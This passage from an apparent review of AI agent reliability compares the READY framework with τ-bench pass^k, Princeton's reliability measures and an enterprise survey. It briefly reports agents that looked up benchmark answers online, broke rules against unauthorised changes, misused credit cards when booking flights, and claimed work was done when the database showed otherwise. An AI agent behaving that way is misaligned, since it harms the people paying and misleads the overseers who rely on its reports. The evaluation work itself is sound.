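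Everyday office work isn't much easier for agents. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, describes ShellBench, a set of 100 tasks in which agents get short requests and work with emails, calendars, receipts and spreadsheets. On average, agents running on leading models fully complete six in ten of these tasks. As calculated earlier, an agent with a 60% success rate could need from 32 to 94 reviews per 100 tasks to reach 88% reliability with a 90% accurate reviewer, and the ShellBench average doesn't narrow that range.

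The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong reports that none met the standard Epoch would apply to an employee. That is a good reason to supervise the models, but one that falls below the standard could still save time if checking its work is quicker than having a person do the task.

### Succeeding every time

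τ-bench simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to a customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. Its best-known measure is pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ separate attempts at the same task. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, and there are $T$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t^{\,k}$$

An agent with a 90% chance of success on every task has a pass^8 of $0.9^8$, or 43%. If it always succeeds on 90 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other ten, its pass^8 is 90%. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, so a large drop from accuracy to pass^k means the agent's failures vary from run to run.

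The repeated runs of clinical audits described earlier allow a similar calculation. Opus 4.8 averaged 72.7% accuracy on 148 cases and got about 64% of them right in all three runs. If it had the same chance of success on every case, that figure would be 38%. Most of its mistakes therefore recur when it repeats the work.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on simple questions grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed four times within a family. Small error rates explain most of this drop, since four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only 88.5% of the time. The models were answering questions, so the results don't show how agents would do over many steps.

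Microsoft's ThinkingBox applies the idea to agents that change records. As Kundu explains in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (2026), it checks the data the agent leaves behind, not what the agent says it did, over twenty runs. This is demanding, since an agent with a 97% chance of success on each run would pass all twenty only 54% of the time.

READY's clinical study has one run per case. That is enough to estimate how many audits will be right, because a hospital normally audits a given record once. Consistency matters more when customers can ask again, or when two people with identical claims should get the same answer. For that kind of work, an organisation would want pass^k as well as a READY profile.

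### Princeton's reliability measures

The Princeton tracker mentioned earlier comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026). They use twelve measures to cover four properties drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A reliable system behaves consistently, withstands disturbances, fails predictably and does limited harm when it fails.

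They tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants with tasks that involve web browsing and files, and 26 tasks from τ-bench. Each model did every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail with a probability of 20%.

For a task on which a share $\hat p$ of the runs succeed, outcome consistency is

$$(2\hat p-1)^2$$

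Five successes out of five score 1, and four out of five score 0.36. Five failures also score 1, because the agent did the same thing every time. In Princeton University's tracker, the least accurate agent, which succeeds on 16.7% of tasks, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one that succeeds on 66.5% has 0.69. (The formula in the preprint gave zero to any task where the five runs weren't unanimous. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.)

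Robustness is the agent's accuracy under disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording the instructions cuts an agent's accuracy from 85% to 68%, its score is 0.80. Most models stayed accurate when tools failed, but they differed considerably in how rewording affected them. READY's clinical study did not test rewording, since each agent saw each audit question in a single wording. A hospital whose staff type their own questions could get worse results than the profile suggests.

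The overall Princeton score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and deliberately leaves out accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in capability. But in the tracker's figures for the 15 agents, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.92, so more accurate agents are generally more reliable. Part of this correlation comes from the score's measure of predictability, the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between an agent's confidence and the outcome. A confident agent improves its Brier score simply by being right more often. Reliability has improved less than accuracy, but the two scales aren't directly comparable, so it is hard to judge how far reliability has fallen behind.

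The Princeton measures and READY can give different impressions of the same model, as they do for GPT-5.5. On GAIA, the Princeton team found it no more reliable than its predecessors, although the new models were noticeably more accurate. On READY's clinical audits, GPT-5.5 had a review rate of 21.3% at the 76% target, compared with 39.2% for GPT-5.4. The tasks differ, and READY counts the extra accuracy that the Princeton score excludes.

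The Princeton average also excludes safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a high average. The tracker's second-ranked agent broke a constraint, such as a rule against unauthorised changes, in about 6% of tasks. READY's counterpart to this safety measure is its optional limit on severe losses, which the clinical study doesn't use.

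The Princeton measures provide no way to turn a score into a staffing decision. They include AUROC, but they don't show how many cases a person should review or how reliable the result would be. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations require minimum scores before moving an agent from a pilot into regular use. A manager would find it easier to set READY's target, because the meaning of "76% of audits correct" is clearer than that of "a consistency of 0.8".

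The tests also cover a narrow range of tasks. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, has argued for testing agents on thousands of different tasks, far more than the 26 customer-service tasks. The Princeton team also found leaks in GAIA. A file available to the agents contained the answers, and some agents went directly to online copies of the benchmark. The team blocked access to both before publishing its final results.

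*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two properties, recoverability and governability, for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems. Recovery matters little for an audit agent but a great deal for one that makes payments. The review also warns that rankings and deployment decisions can change with the sample of tasks, the judge and the choice of held-out cases, as GLM-5.2's failure illustrates.

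### Two agents with the same accuracy

An imagined agent, called the variable agent here, checks 100 invoices against purchase orders. On the 70 routine invoices, it is right every time and states 95% confidence. The other 30 are in foreign currencies. It is right on each of these in half of its runs and states 60% confidence.

A second, steady agent is always right on 85 of the invoices and always wrong on the other 15. It states 90% confidence on every invoice. The table assumes a 90% accurate reviewer, an 88% target and no safety margin.

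| Measure | Variable agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 85% | 85% |
| pass^4 | 72% | 85% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Invoices a person must review | 30 | 100 |
| Reliability after review | 97% | 90% |

The two agents have the same accuracy score. The steady one scores higher on pass^4 and consistency, but it is useless under READY's policy because nothing distinguishes its 15 mistakes from its correct answers, so a person has to check everything. The variable agent looks unreliable when it repeats its work, but it is unsure about the invoices it is likely to get wrong. If it worked alone, a supplier who resubmitted a foreign invoice would often get a different answer. Under READY's policy, a person handles all of those invoices, so the inconsistency does little harm.

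With only five runs per invoice, chance can hide some of the difference. The variable agent's measured consistency would average about 0.76, because some of the invoices it has a 50% chance of getting right would happen to come out mostly right or mostly wrong.

A test like GDPval could give yet another result. If both agents write clumsy explanations, accountants might prefer a colleague's report to either agent's nearly every time. That preference would matter if the explanations went to clients, but it would hardly matter if the company only needed to know which invoices to pay.

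### Does READY alone cover all six dimensions?

The READY paper includes a table that compares the method with 11 other works or families of work on six dimensions. READY gets a tick for all six, and no other row gets more than three. Chatrath and colleagues call it the only approach that combines them all. The ticks describe what the method allows, which is more than the clinical study did:

| Dimension | What READY allows | What the clinical study did |
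|---|---|---|
| Executable task | Any multi-step work its software can run | Ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases |
| Interaction | Real or simulated users and supervisors | None |
| Reliability | Success rate measured against a target | Observed it on accepted cases and assumed it on reviewed ones |
| Operating cost | Cost of running the agent plus cost of review | Reported the share of cases reviewed, but no money |
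| Human oversight | Approval, correction, review or takeover | Applied a confidence cutoff with a hypothetical reviewer |
| Statistical qualification | Lower confidence bound on new cases | Calculated one for each policy |

The other benchmarks in the table seem to get ticks only for what they measure. By that standard, READY would get a cross for interaction and at most partial marks for cost and oversight. It is also reasonable to rate a method on its general formulation, and learning to defer gets its tick for human oversight on much the same basis.

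The table's columns also favour READY. There are none for repeated runs, reworded instructions or the severity of failures, and the clinical study reports no results for any of these.

The table has no row for Rabanser and colleagues' framework, although their preprint appeared seven months before the READY paper. The framework should get ticks for executable tasks and for interaction, since τ-bench agents talk to simulated customers. It should also get one for reliability if τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, gets one for measuring success across trials. It might get a partial mark for cost, because it measures how much an agent's spending varies between runs.

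Another omission is *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025), which reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, at a total cost of about $40,000, or $1.84 per run. In the logs, some agents looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, and some misused credit cards when booking flights. READY's clinical policy could not prevent the card misuse, because a person who reviews a finished booking sees the misuse only after the payment.

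Some of the works in the table are becoming dated. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes how the company tests models, lists Humanity's Last Exam and a telecom test from τ²-bench as legacy evaluations. It still lists a version of GDPval as current.

None of this work is closely comparable to READY on its central task. Rabanser and colleagues neither choose a review policy nor test one on new cases, and the benchmarks of professional work have no reviewer to assign cases to. READY's design covers all six dimensions, as claimed, but the evidence published so far better supports the claim that READY is unusual in testing a fixed review policy against a reliability target on held-out cases.

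### How companies decide

As of early December 2026, there is no known independent assessment of READY, company that uses it or paper that cites it.

A survey by the news site VentureBeat gives some idea of how companies make these decisions without READY. VentureBeat asked whether organisations let AI agents change code or systems in live use after automated tests alone, without human approval. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August, 56% of respondents at organisations that deploy autonomous agents said they already allow this for some changes or are building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July. The share who expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

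The 56% combines the 32% of organisations that already let agents make unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that are still building the capability.

The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about nine points, and these respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. The July and August surveys also had different respondents. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 44% of the July group and 53% of the August group. Their larger share in August doesn't explain the fall, because the figure among decision-makers alone also dropped, from 88% to 61%.

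The survey is better evidence that trust fell than of how much it fell. It also found that the share of respondents using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups surveyed probably differed in other ways too, which may explain some of the apparent loss of trust.

Among respondents whose organisations test agents or other language-model features before release, 61% said that within the past year at least one had passed internal tests and then caused a failure that reached customers. A company with many such features could easily have had one such failure, and the figure doesn't show why the tests missed the problem. READY's confidence bound would help if a company had tested on too few cases. But if the cases were unlike the real work, READY would also miss the problem unless the company collected better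 ones.

When VentureBeat asked which investment in reliability would grow most over the next year, 30% of respondents chose human review, 26% chose tools for monitoring live systems and 21% chose automated testing. The gap between the top two could be due to chance. Still, many companies apparently expect to spend more on human review, and READY is designed to estimate how much of it they need.

The surveyed companies that already allow unreviewed changes do so only for low-risk agents and changes, so their decision depends partly on how much damage a mistake could do. READY's clinical policy depends only on the agent's confidence, so it would accept a high-stakes verdict at 95% and send a trivial one at 70% to a clinician. An organisation could consider both by setting a stricter confidence cutoff for work where mistakes could do more damage. READY's general method permits such a policy,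 but the clinical study doesn't test one.
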